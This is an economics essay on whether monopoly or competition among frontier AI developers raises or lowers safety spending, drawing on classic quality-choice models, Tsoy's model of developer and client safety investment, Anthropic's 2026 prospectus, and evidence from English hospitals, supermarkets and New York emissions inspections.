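# Market power, monopoly rents and incentives to invest in AI safety

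## Market power, profit and the kinds of safety a developer pays for

Industrial economics is the study of markets in which one or a few firms can influence the price. Economists in the field have long asked whether a monopolist spends more than competing firms do on product quality, research and accident prevention. The same question now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their safety spending is the money, staff, computing power and release delay they devote to making harm from a model less likely or less severe. It might rise or fall with consolidation, meaning a drop in the number of independent frontier developers through merger, exit or one firm's dominance.

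Market power has no single effect on safety spending, because profit affects a developer's means to pay for safety, while competition affects its motive. A firm that earns more than it needs to stay in business can pay for safety that no customer asked for, but it may not want to. Competition can strengthen that motive, since customers may leave a careless firm for a careful one, or weaken it, since a firm that tests for longer may lose customers to faster rivals. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety research. They added that if AI came to pose serious dangers, governments might have to give up some competition to keep people safe. That advice assumes that a less competitive industry would be more careful, which economic theory does not guarantee.

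### Market power and rent

Market power is a firm's ability to hold price above cost without losing its customers. Economists measure it with the Lerner index,

L = (P − MC) / P,

where P is the price and MC the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The index is 0 when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes negligible beside the price. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens (the fragments of words by which developers meter a model's output) and spends $4 on the computing power to produce them. Its index is (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6.

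Customers' readiness to leave limits how high the index can go. A profit-maximising firm sets L equal to 1/ε, where ε is the percentage of its sales it loses when it raises its price by one per cent. An index of 0.6 corresponds to an ε of about 1.7. If a close substitute appears and ε rises to 5, the most profitable index drops to 0.2 and the price to $5, with no change in cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the leading developers of November 2024 were close to the limit of this process, Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut one another until price barely covers marginal cost.

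A developer can have a high Lerner index without a high profit, because marginal cost excludes the expense of training the model, which is the same for ten customers as for ten million. Rent is the profit above what a firm needs to keep its capital and staff in their present use. If the developer in the example sells two billion units a year, it collects $12 billion over marginal cost. The rent is $3 billion if training, salaries and an ordinary return to investors take up $9 billion of that, and zero if they take up all of it, though the Lerner index is 0.6 in both cases.

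Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may be in roughly that position. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and an amended filing shows third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the capital it had raised at $141 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Investors can therefore fund safety work before a developer earns any rent, though they do so in the hope of rent later, and Anthropic has promised far more than its cash to suppliers of computing power ($895.4 billion, according to Financial Express). A lack of current rent is a poor explanation for low safety spending at a firm that can raise this much money, though it may explain more at a firm that investors no longer want to fund.

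### Who suffers when a model fails

"Safety" covers several goods, and a developer has different reasons to pay for each.

Buyers notice and pay for some kinds of safety, such as reliability or the refusal to give bad advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to handle customer relations. If the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors like this and sets catastrophic risks aside, so the paper's findings about competition do not carry over to catastrophes.

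A developer also has a reason to protect its own future profit. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, wiped the records of thousands of client companies, the clients could sue, regulators could suspend sales, and the developer could close. Its owners would then lose its continuation value, the profit it was expected to earn by staying open, which banking economists call charter value. Anthropic described a milder risk in its prospectus, warning investors that a failure to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand, business and finances, as NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

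Another kind of safety protects outsiders, people who neither bought the model nor own the firm. Anthropic names cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as possible misuses, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times's *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, would also largely harm outsiders. Harm to outsiders that the firm does not pay for is called external harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a textbook market failure and gives the already common example of a person using an AI system to make intimate images of someone without consent, where the harm to the victim does not appear in any developer's accounts.

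One event can belong to more than one of these categories. An attack on a power grid using a developer's model would hurt outsiders and might also put the developer out of business. But a firm can't lose more than it is worth, so the owners of a $1 trillion company would lose no more money from an accident that does $5 trillion of damage than from one that does $1 trillion. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay for the harm it does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of insurance for frontier AI, finds little evidence of this problem in its traditional form among major developers. That is plausible for ordinary lawsuits against firms this large, but it is less reassuring about the very largest accidents.

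### The next dollar

A firm that cares about profit spends on safety until spending more would no longer raise its expected profit. Safety spending brings in extra revenue from buyers who value the improvement, protects the firm's continuation value (the value of its future profits) by making a ruinous accident less likely, and reduces its liability for damages and fines. The firm weighs these gains against the direct cost and the ground it loses to rivals by devoting staff, chips and time to safety instead of to a better or earlier model.

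The gains from safety spending shrink as spending grows. In Tsoy's model, the cost of accidents falls in proportion to 1/n^β, where n is the amount of safety-training data and β describes how easily the AI model learns from it. If β is one half, each halving of the cost requires four times as much data. Tsoy defines the developer's profit as its fees minus the expense of running the AI model and its safety investment. Since the travel agency, not the developer, takes the blame for bad advice, safety pays the developer only through higher fees. The profit equation has no term for the firm's survival. It also has no term for falling behind competitors, because the main model has a single developer and assumes that more safety data never makes the product less useful.

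An example with invented numbers shows how the five terms combine. Suppose a firm can spend another $10 million on an extra week of testing, which would lower the yearly chance of a ruinous accident by one in ten thousand. Suppose also that the firm is worth $50 billion with a rival and $100 billion without one.

| $ million | With a rival | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | 3 | 1 |
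| Continuation value saved | 5 | 10 |
| Liability avoided | 1 | 1 |
| Direct cost | −10 | −10 |
| Ground lost to rivals | −4 | 0 |
| Net gain | −5 | +2 |

In this example, the monopolist runs the test and the competitor skips it. But suppose that buyers value the test enough to bring the competitor $8 million of business, that the test causes no delay, and that the monopoly is worth only $70 billion. The competitor would then gain $4 million by testing, while the monopolist, whose customers have nowhere else to go, would lose $1 million. If the test also prevented $40 million of damage to outsiders, and courts would have charged the firm for $1 million of it, neither firm would count the other $39 million when deciding whether to test.

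Most mechanisms that economists use to connect market structure to safety change one of these terms. Competition for customers and regulated prices change the extra revenue. The prospect of monopoly profit raises the continuation value. Races for speed and research that rivals can copy increase the ground lost to rivals. Sheltered managers are a partial exception, since they may not weigh these terms carefully.

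Liability is perhaps the hardest of the five terms to quantify. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the people who use it.

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* in Yeni Şafak. The same article reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the firm's revenue in the latest quarter, which makes a month of extra testing expensive. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its pace of development unless the rest of the industry does so too. Prospectuses list every conceivable risk to the share price, so this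 evidence shows that Anthropic regards this loss of ground as real, but doesn't measure how much ground a careful firm loses.

Managers may also give some weight to harm that doesn't cost the company money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, though the duty sets no exact weights. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little to say about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is meant to warn investors and is weak evidence of how managers spend. Rent matters most when managers want to protect outsiders at a loss, because they can use it to pay for that protection. Without rent,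 they need investors who will tolerate the loss.

### Counting safety when the number of firms changes

Even with a clear forecast of what each firm would do, "more safety spending" is ambiguous. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion of a $20 billion budget on safety. They merge and drop one of two similar training programmes, and the combined firm spends $1.8 billion of a $30 billion budget on safety. Total safety spending has fallen from $2 billion to $1.8 billion, but its share of the budget has risen from 5% to 6%.

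| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending per firm | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Safety spending, industry total | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Safety's share of resources | 5% | 6% |

Spending per firm has risen by 80 per cent and the industry total has fallen by 10 per cent, so a critic of the merger and a lawyer defending it could each cite an accurate figure. The lower total may buy more distinct work. If each firm had been spending $400 million on tests that duplicated the other's, the industry was getting $1.6 billion worth of distinct work before the merger and could get $1.8 billion worth now.

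The public cares about risk, which can diverge from all three measures. Suppose each of the two old models had a 2 per cent chance per year of an accident costing $10 billion, for a combined expected loss of $400 million a year. The merged firm's single model serves both sets of customers, so its accident would cost $20 billion, and the chance must fall below 2 per cent before the public is better off. As Bengio and colleagues describe, when many applications depend on one model, a fault in that model spreads to all of them.

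How the number of firms fell also matters. In a merger, one management inherits both firms' research staff and test results and decides what to keep. When a weak firm closes, its customers move to the survivors, but its safety researchers may leave the industry, and the survivors may compete as hard as before. If the firm was weak because it tested for longer than the others, its exit removes the most careful developer. A developer can also become dominant by pulling so far ahead that the others no longer train models near the frontier. The leader then gains market power without gaining anyone's staff, while the others stay in business and can still release something dangerous.

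AI developers also vary in how independent they are of their rivals. Google and Amazon each own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products, as Yeni Şafak notes, and Google also trains competing models. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from the AI business of SpaceX, another competitor, according to Hindustan Times. A company that profits from its rival's success has less reason to undercut it, even though the two count as separate firms.

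A few very large firms make up the frontier AI market of late 2026, and they have little lasting power over price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, the owner of xAI, in June. By October, Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, counted Meta at the frontier alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls it a two-horse race, with annualised revenue of $81 billion at Anthropic and about $70 billion at OpenAI. This description understates Google's position. Its Gemini 4 Carbon led a widely cited capability index until a new Claude model displaced it in November, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google's models also drew more spending than Anthropic's on one marketplace, OpenRouter, on 30 November, according to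 EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). The OECD, in *Artificial Intelligence markets*, describes a highly oligopolistic market with contested leadership, in which quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Patience argues that models anyone can download hold prices down further, whether or not they win many customers. Yet investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion each, on Parekh's figures, which makes sense only if they expect large profits that neither firm is earning yet.

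## How a monopolist chooses quality that buyers can see

A safer model brings its developer extra revenue only if some buyers will pay more for it, and a firm that charges everyone the same price can't collect the full amount each buyer would pay. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, Spence (1975) worked out how this limit affects a monopolist's choice of quality. Sheshinski published a similar analysis a year later, and his examples of quality included the safety, speed and frequency of transport. Both assumed that buyers can judge quality before they pay, so their results apply to a chatbot's visible error rate, but much less to flaws that nobody notices until an accident.

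### The marginal buyer and the average buyer

Suppose a monopolist sells one unit of quality s to each of q buyers. Let P(q, s) be the highest price at which it can sell all q units. This price equals the value that the marginal buyer, the one willing to pay the least, puts on the product. The other buyers, whom economists call inframarginal, would have paid more.

Now let the firm improve the product slightly while still selling q units. It can raise its price by exactly the amount at which the marginal buyer values the improvement, because that buyer would leave if the price rose any further. All q buyers pay the increase. The monopolist therefore goes on improving the product until

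q × ∂P(q, s)/∂s = ∂C(q, s)/∂s,

where C is total cost and the symbol ∂/∂s stands for the change that a small rise in quality brings about. A planner who wanted the largest combined benefit for buyers and firm would count what the improvement is worth to every buyer, and would stop where

q × A(q, s) = ∂C(q, s)/∂s, with A(q, s) = (1/q) ∫₀^q ∂P(t, s)/∂s dt.

A is the average buyer's valuation of the improvement. The two conditions differ only in whose valuation they multiply by q.

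A monopolist with 100 buyers is considering an improvement that costs 300. If the marginal buyer values it at 2 and the average buyer at 5, the monopolist can raise its price by 2 and collect 200 more, so it declines, although the improvement is worth 500 to its buyers. If the marginal buyer values it at 4 and the average buyer at 2.5, the monopolist can collect 400 more and goes ahead, although the improvement is worth only 250. Buyers then each pay 4 more for something worth 2.5 to them on average, so they lose 150 as a group, while the firm gains 100.

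At a given output, a monopolist therefore supplies too little quality if less eager buyers also value improvements less, and too much if they value improvements more. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) restates Spence's result in this form. *Monopoly*, Ellison's MIT lecture slides (2022), points out that if all buyers are alike, the marginal buyer is the average buyer, so the monopolist chooses the efficient quality.

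The test is hard to apply to a real firm. Sales figures show how customers at the margin react to a change, but not how much it is worth to customers who would buy anyway. Spence saw this as the regulator's main difficulty, and Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, objects that nobody observes these inframarginal values in practice. Sibly also describes a kind of value that the seller may be unable to capture. A household may want high water pressure in case of fire, yet use no more water because of it. A water company that charges by volume earns nothing from that benefit and tends to supply too little pressure. Similarly, a business that pays an AI developer by the token may want protection against a rare data leak, yet buy no more tokens because of it. The developer could recover some of that value through a fixed subscription fee.

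### When the monopolist also sells less

The comparison so far has held output fixed, but a monopolist also sells to fewer people than a planner would serve. The people left out are those least willing to pay, who often care least about quality. A planner would serve them too, and might choose a lower quality because the average buyer would then care less about it. Ellison notes that this effect and the one at fixed output often work in opposite directions.

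These effects can cancel exactly. Suppose that buyers' tastes for quality are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that a buyer with taste θ values a product of quality s at θs, and that each unit of the product costs s²/2 to supply. The monopolist sells quality 2/3 to the third of buyers with the strongest taste for quality. Their average taste is 5/6, so the efficient quality for them would be 5/6, and the firm undersupplies quality at its own output. But the planner would also choose quality 2/3, because it would serve two thirds of the market, twice as many buyers as the monopolist, and their average taste is 2/3.

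That result depends on quality adding to the cost of every unit. A filter that checks each of a model's answers adds to the cost of each answer, but a developer pays for a month of testing once, however many customers it has. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) analyses digital goods whose cost depends only on the best version the firm builds. Copies are free, so the planner gives everyone the best version and sets its quality by the average taste in the whole population. The monopolist instead sets quality by the marginal buyer's valuation multiplied by the share of people who get the best version, and always builds something worse than the planner would. With the same tastes as before and a development cost of s²/2 per potential customer, the planner chooses quality 1/2 for everyone. The monopolist sells to the half of the population that values quality most.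 The marginal buyer in that half has a taste of 1/2, so the monopolist's gain from another step of quality is 1/2 × 1/2, and it stops at quality 1/4. This less favourable result for monopoly is the more relevant one for safety work that a developer pays for once per model.

Price is a poor guide to whether a monopolist supplies too little quality. Sheshinski showed that when less eager buyers value quality less, a monopolist can't both charge less than the planner and supply more quality, but any other combination is possible. Amir and colleagues constructed a case in which the monopolist charges 2 for a product of quality 1, while the planner would charge 9 for one of quality 3. The monopolist still earns a margin because its product costs only 1 to make, whereas the planner would sell at cost. A dominant developer's AI model could likewise be cheap because it is a lower-quality product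 that costs less to make.

### Cheap versions that are worse than they need to be

Many firms sell several versions of a product and let customers choose among them. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) studies a monopolist that knows how tastes vary in the market but can't tell what any particular buyer's tastes are. If the cheap version is good, customers who would otherwise pay for the expensive one may buy it instead.

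Suppose there are three buyers, two with a taste of 2 and one with a taste of 3. Each values a unit of quality s at taste times s, and the unit costs s²/2 to make. Quality is efficient when its marginal cost equals the buyer's taste, so the high-taste buyer should get quality 3 and the others quality 2. The monopolist can charge the two low-taste buyers the full amount that the cheap version is worth to them. At that price, the high-taste buyer would gain (3 − 2) times the cheap version's quality by buying it, so the firm has to leave that buyer an equal gain on the expensive version. Lowering the quality of the cheap version therefore lets the firm charge more for the expensive one.

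The monopolist lowers the cheap version's quality until the profit it loses on ordinary buyers matches what it gains from keen ones:

n₁(θ₁ − C′(s₁)) = n₂(θ₂ − θ₁).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ordinary and keen buyers, θ₁ and θ₂ are their tastes for quality, s₁ is the quality of the cheap version, and C′ is the marginal cost of quality. With the numbers above, 2 × (2 − s₁) = 1 × (3 − 2), so s₁ is 1.5.

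| | Cheap version at efficient quality | Cheap version as the monopolist makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of cheap version | 2 | 1.5 |
| Price of cheap version | 4 | 3 |
| Price of dear version (quality 3) | 7 | 7.5 |
| Total profit | 6.5 | 6.75 |

The firm makes the cheap version worse to get the extra 0.5 from the keen buyer. This also saves a little on production, but less than the firm loses by charging the ordinary buyers a lower price.

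If two of the three buyers are keen, the condition becomes 1 × (2 − s₁) = 2 × (3 − 2), so s₁ is zero. The monopolist drops the cheap version and sells nothing to the ordinary buyer, even though quality 2 would cost 2 to make and be worth 4 to that buyer. The keen buyers get quality 3 in both cases, so a reviewer who tested only the expensive version would find nothing wrong.

A regulator might respond by banning inferior versions. For digital goods, Dall'Ara and Sartori find that such a ban gives more buyers the undamaged product but lowers its quality. A seller with many versions can target each increase in quality at the group of buyers that brings in the most revenue for that increase. If it can sell only one version, it has to choose a single group for the whole product, so the last increase earns less and the firm invests less in it. A rule requiring the same safeguards for every customer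 could therefore weaken the best safeguards on offer, if those safeguards depended only on buyers' willingness to pay.

### A second seller may choose to be worse

A rival that enters a market may offer a worse product than the existing one. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, modelled firms that first decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, and finally set prices after seeing each other's qualities. Two firms with identical products would undercut each other until neither made any money, so one chooses the top quality and the other chooses something lower. The second firm does this to avoid a price war rather than to save money, since the model assumes that production costs nothing at any quality.

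An example with invented numbers that satisfy their conditions shows how strong the motive is. The market has 1,200 buyers, with incomes spread evenly between $1,000 and $3,000. A buyer's satisfaction is the income left after the purchase, multiplied by 1 without the product and by 2 with the best possible version. The second firm earns the most from a version with a multiplier of 1.25. It sells this to the poorest 200 buyers for $200 each, while the leader charges the other 1,000 buyers $625 each. If the second firm raised its multiplier to 1.9, each firm would keep the same customers, but the second firm's price would fall to about $18 and the leader's to about $83.

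A single firm that sold only the best version would charge $750 and reach 900 people. But if the two firms merged, the new owner could also keep selling the inferior version, and on these numbers it would earn about 2 per cent more by doing so.

| | One firm, best version only | Two rival firms | Merged firm, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of best version | $750 | $625 | $764 |
| Buyers of best version | 900 | 1,000 | about 825 |
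| Price of inferior version | none sold | $200 | $248 |
| Buyers of inferior version | 0 | 200 | about 230 |
| People without the product | 300 | 0 | about 145 |

Entry adds a low-quality seller here, which lowers the average quality of the products on sale. But more people buy the best version than under a single firm, because the leader has to cut its price. Judging safety by the worst product on the market favors the single firm with one version, while counting the users of the best product favors the rivals, and the merger does badly on both measures.

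Shaked and Sutton's result changes with three or more firms. No firm wants to be the worst of three, because the other two would take all its customers, so every firm chooses the top quality and profits fall to zero. A third firm that foresees this stays out if entry costs anything. This conclusion requires the richest buyer to earn between two and four times as much as the poorest, and more firms can survive if incomes are spread more widely. The assumption that quality is costless fits AI less well, because reaching the best available quality costs billions of dollars.

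Dall'Ara and Sartori assume that quality costs money, and they are more pessimistic about competition. In their model, each firm commits to its best version before prices are set, and can also sell degraded copies of it. Competition then drives the price of the second-best firm's product to zero, because the leader can offer a copy just as good. Only the leader earns anything, and only on the quality that no other firm can match. Firms that expect this invest less than a monopolist would, though more buyers end up with a product that hasn't been degraded. In the AI market, free models that anyone can download already play a role somewhat like that of the second-best product.

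### Whose taste sets an AI model's safeguards

Many safeguards apply to a whole model. When a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, it refuses them for every customer, and every customer benefits from testing before release. This is Spence's setting, in which all buyers get the same quality. But developers also sell cheaper and more expensive tiers, and they reserve some versions for vetted customers. By Mussa and Rosen's reasoning, a dominant developer has a motive to keep, say, its best protection against invented facts out of the cheap tier. A cheap tier may also be worse simply because it runs on less computing power, so a gap between the tiers would not prove that the developer had acted on this motive.

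Vetting customers weakens the analogy further. Mussa and Rosen's monopolist degrades the cheap version because it can't tell how much each customer values quality. If it could, it would sell each customer the efficient quality and charge what that quality is worth to them. A developer that vets large clients and negotiates with each one separately is closer to that position, so it has less reason to degrade any version.

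These models also assume that buyers agree which version is better and differ only in how much they would pay for it, but buyers disagree about safeguards. The travel agency in Tsoy's example would pay for a more cautious model. A security company that breaks into its clients' networks to test them may find refusals a nuisance and pay extra for a version with fewer safeguards.

How many safeguards a monopolist provides therefore depends on who the marginal buyer is. That buyer could be a bank that will let an AI agent handle customers' accounts only once it trusts the safeguards, while the developer's eager customers are programmers who care mostly about speed. The monopolist would then provide more safeguards than its average customer wants. If the marginal buyer is instead a hobbyist who would cancel after one more needless refusal, the monopolist would provide fewer than the average customer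 wants.

A large developer has both kinds of customer and can charge them different prices, but it may have to give them the same safeguards. Spence's condition extends to this case if we multiply the marginal buyer's valuation in each group by the number of buyers in it and add the results. Suppose a safeguard costs 300, the marginal business customer values it at 6, and the marginal consumer would pay 1 to avoid it. With 60 business customers and 40 consumers, the safeguard brings in 360 − 40 = 320, and the firm adopts it. With 40 business customers and 60 consumers, it brings in 240 − 60 = 180, and the firm does not adopt it, although the number of competitors is the same. A merger could therefore improve a developer's safeguards if it shifted sales towards cautious businesses, or weaken them if it shifted sales towards impatient consumers.

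### Harm to people who are not customers

The planner in these models counts only the benefits to buyers and the profits of firms. Amir and colleagues apply Spence's model to environmentally friendly goods, so they have to defend leaving out environmental damage. They suggest that buyers may already consider the damage when deciding what to pay, or that it may be small enough for nature to repair. They concede that few populations of consumers are so conscientious, and that the planner's side of the model fits some products, such as cars, badly. Neither defence applies when someone uses an AI model in a cyberattack on a hospital and harms patients who never bought one.

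To include outsiders, let H(q, s) be the external harm from q units of quality s. The planner's condition becomes

q × A(q, s) − ∂H(q, s)/∂s = ∂C(q, s)/∂s.

Better safeguards reduce harm, so ∂H/∂s is negative and subtracting it adds to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs 300, prevents 10,000 of expected harm to outsiders, and is worth nothing to any buyer. Spence's monopolist rejects it, and so does Spence's planner, who weighs the cost of 300 against a benefit to buyers of 0. A planner who also counted harm to outsiders would adopt it. So the quality this literature calls "efficient" can be far too low for the public, and a monopolist that oversupplies safeguards by its customers' standards may benefit outsiders.

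By selling less, a monopolist could also protect outsiders if harm grows with use. In the earlier example, the monopolist served one third of the market, while the planner would have served two thirds. Serving half as many users would halve a harm proportional to the number of users, such as the flow of fraudulent messages. It would do much less to prevent a harm that requires only one malicious customer, especially if that customer is willing to pay the monopolist's price.

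## When rivals compete for customers on safety

A monopolist's customers can pay its price or go without, but customers of competing firms can also switch to a rival. Competition therefore raises a firm's reward for a safety improvement if buyers can see it, want it and can easily switch. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year and keeps 60 cents of each dollar after marginal cost. If better protection against data leaks would win it 2 per cent more business from a rival, the protection is worth $120 million a year. Without a rival to take customers from, it might gain only 0.2 per cent, or $12 million. Competition also raises the cost of safeguards that customers dislike. A filter that sends 2 per cent of the developer's business to a rival costs it $120 million a year, while a monopolist might lose only the few customers who stop using AI.

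Competition also makes customers more sensitive to price, which shrinks the profit on each customer that safety attracts. A textbook rule, the Dorfman–Steiner condition, combines the two effects. A firm earns the most when

safety spending / revenue = L × η,

where L is the Lerner index and η is the percentage by which sales rise when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. With L at 0.6 and η at 0.1, the firm spends 6 per cent of its revenue on safety. Suppose a rival appears and L falls to 0.2. If η doubles, the share falls to 4 per cent, and if η quadruples, it rises to 8 per cent. But if a regulator fixes the price so that L stays at 0.6, even a doubling of η raises the share to 12 per cent. So competition is more likely to improve safety when firms can't compete on price.

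### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can make AI safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told TIME in *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes can spark a "race to the top" on safety. If a careful developer succeeds commercially, its rivals have a reason to copy its precautions. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has claimed that buyers want safe products. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The article compares Anthropic's reports on its models' limits and on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to a carmaker's crash-test results. Such reports give buyers confidence and set an informal minimum standard for other developers.

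The comparison with crash tests also shows where the argument is weakest. A buyer studies crash tests mainly to learn how well a car protects the people inside it. Likewise, a company choosing an AI model has good reason to ask whether the model will invent facts or leak the company's files, but much less reason to pay for a lower chance that some other customer will use it to design a pathogen. Customers therefore press developers for reliability more than for the protection of outsiders. Claude's more than 300,000 business users have been cited as a sign of demand for safe behaviour, but that number doesn't measure how many chose Claude for its safety.

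Rivals may also adopt similar precautions for reasons unrelated to customers. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that developers' similar safety frameworks do not prove that Anthropic started a race to the top, because all of them faced the same pressure from regulators. Developers might also copy a precaution to attract researchers who care about safety. In either case, the precaution could survive a merger that left customers with no alternative supplier.

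### One developer and many competing clients

Tsoy's model shows how competition can create demand for safety even when the developer itself has no competitors. The developer first decides how much safety data to train its model on. It then bargains with each client firm separately over a fee. Each client next decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and finally the clients compete for consumers. Each client's cost per unit of output is

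c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, k is the amount of the client's own safety data, n is the amount of the developer's, and β is again the ease of learning. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data carry over to the client's task. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the developer's examples help a client as much as 100 of its own, but they help every client at once.

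A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly at its competitors' expense. By Tsoy's formulas, if there are two clients and their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, $1 of every $4 that a client gains from safety comes from its competitor. With five clients, $4 of every $7 comes from competitors. The industry gains nothing from these transfers, so competing clients invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. That may still be too little for the public. Tsoy also compares the clients' choice with the level that maximises profits plus consumers' benefit from the product, but this measure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

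The developer, by contrast, may invest too little. It pays for safety data before it bargains, and then receives fees worth only part of the data's value to clients. Suppose it receives half of each client's gain through a subscription fee and ρ is one half. While clients are still adding their own data, the developer collects only about a quarter as much as would maximise the industry's profit. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but each bargains alone.

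More bargaining power would lead the developer to invest more in safety, which supports the case for market power. But clients respond by cutting their own safety training, so the finished product becomes safer only once the developer provides more safety than the clients would have chosen. A second developer would probably weaken the first one's bargaining position, but it would also let clients compare the safety of two models. Tsoy's main analysis can't show which effect would be larger.

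Each additional client also leaves its competitors with fewer sales and less to gain from preventing accidents. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented values, assuming that accident costs halve when the effective amount of safety data doubles and that the developer's data cost a tenth as much as the clients'.

| Number of clients | Effective safety data behind each client's model | Safety spending, developer and clients together |
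|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 123 |
| 10 | 44 | 248 |
| 15 | 37 | 140 |
| 50 | 40 | 156 |

As the number of clients rises from two to ten, total spending doubles but each model becomes less safe, because the firms collect data separately, each for its own use. At about fifteen clients, the developer's data replace the clients' own. After that, each new client makes the developer's data more valuable, so safety improves again, though with these numbers it never returns to its starting level.

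These are numbers of client firms, such as travel agencies, and a merger between two AI developers would not change them. The results also do not extend to catastrophic risk, which Tsoy leaves out.

### Hospitals with and without price competition

English hospitals have competed under both negotiated and fixed prices. In January 2006, the government required family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and by that year it was paying hospitals a fixed price for almost every treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied to all of them but put more pressure on those with many rivals nearby, so the paper tested whether death rates fell more in less concentrated markets, where patients were spread across more hospitals.

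A 10 per cent fall in hospital concentration went with a 2.5 per cent fall in the death rate of heart-attack patients, or about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2 per cent. Patients also went home sooner, and spending did not measurably rise. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect when they ran the same test on 2001 and 2003, before the reform. In the published version of the study, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). The economists valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

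Competition seems to have had the opposite effect when hospitals negotiated their prices. From 1991, they competed for contracts from local health authorities, which bargained over price and quality but had very little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) found that competition in that period made care worse. The Dorfman–Steiner condition suggests why. Buyers who could see the price but not the death rate were likely to respond much more to a discount than to better care, so competition reduced L without raising η much.

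A critic writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, objected that Gaynor and colleagues relied on routine administrative records, which may not fully separate a hospital's performance from how ill its patients were. The critic considered the benefit of competition marginal at best. That seems too dismissive, because comparing each hospital with its own past removes lasting differences between hospitals' patients, but the records could still miss a change in who was admitted.

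The improvement in heart-attack care is surprising because ambulances take those patients to the nearest hospital, so they don't choose where to go. Hospitals competing for other patients seem to have improved care more generally. A developer that competes on reliability might likewise become better at preventing failures that its customers never see. But such side benefits have limits. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on rates of MRSA, an infection resistant to common antibiotics, and the heart-attack patients who benefited were still the hospitals' own patients rather than outsiders.

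### Full shelves and lenient garages

Shoppers can see an empty shelf, and supermarkets respond to competition by keeping shelves full. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, used the data behind the US consumer price index to track out-of-stock products and found that competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third. The chains may have done little to cut prices in response. *The Competitive Effects of Entry* reports that a new Walmart within a mile cut an existing supermarket's revenue by 16 per cent but had no effect on its prices.

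Supermarkets choose where to open, so a link between competition and quality could reflect differences between neighbourhoods. Busso and Galiani avoided this problem in *The Causal Effect of Competition on Prices and Quality* by randomising the entry of 61 shops into 72 markets in the Dominican Republic. Six months later, prices had fallen by 2 to 6 per cent and reported service quality had risen. Competition can therefore improve quality even when prices are free to fall, at least when customers experience the quality directly.

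When customers don't want a safeguard, competition can weaken it, as it did with vehicle inspections in New York State. Private garages there test cars' emissions for a price set by the state. Motorists choose the garage and want to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra competitor turned slightly more than one failure in a hundred into a pass.

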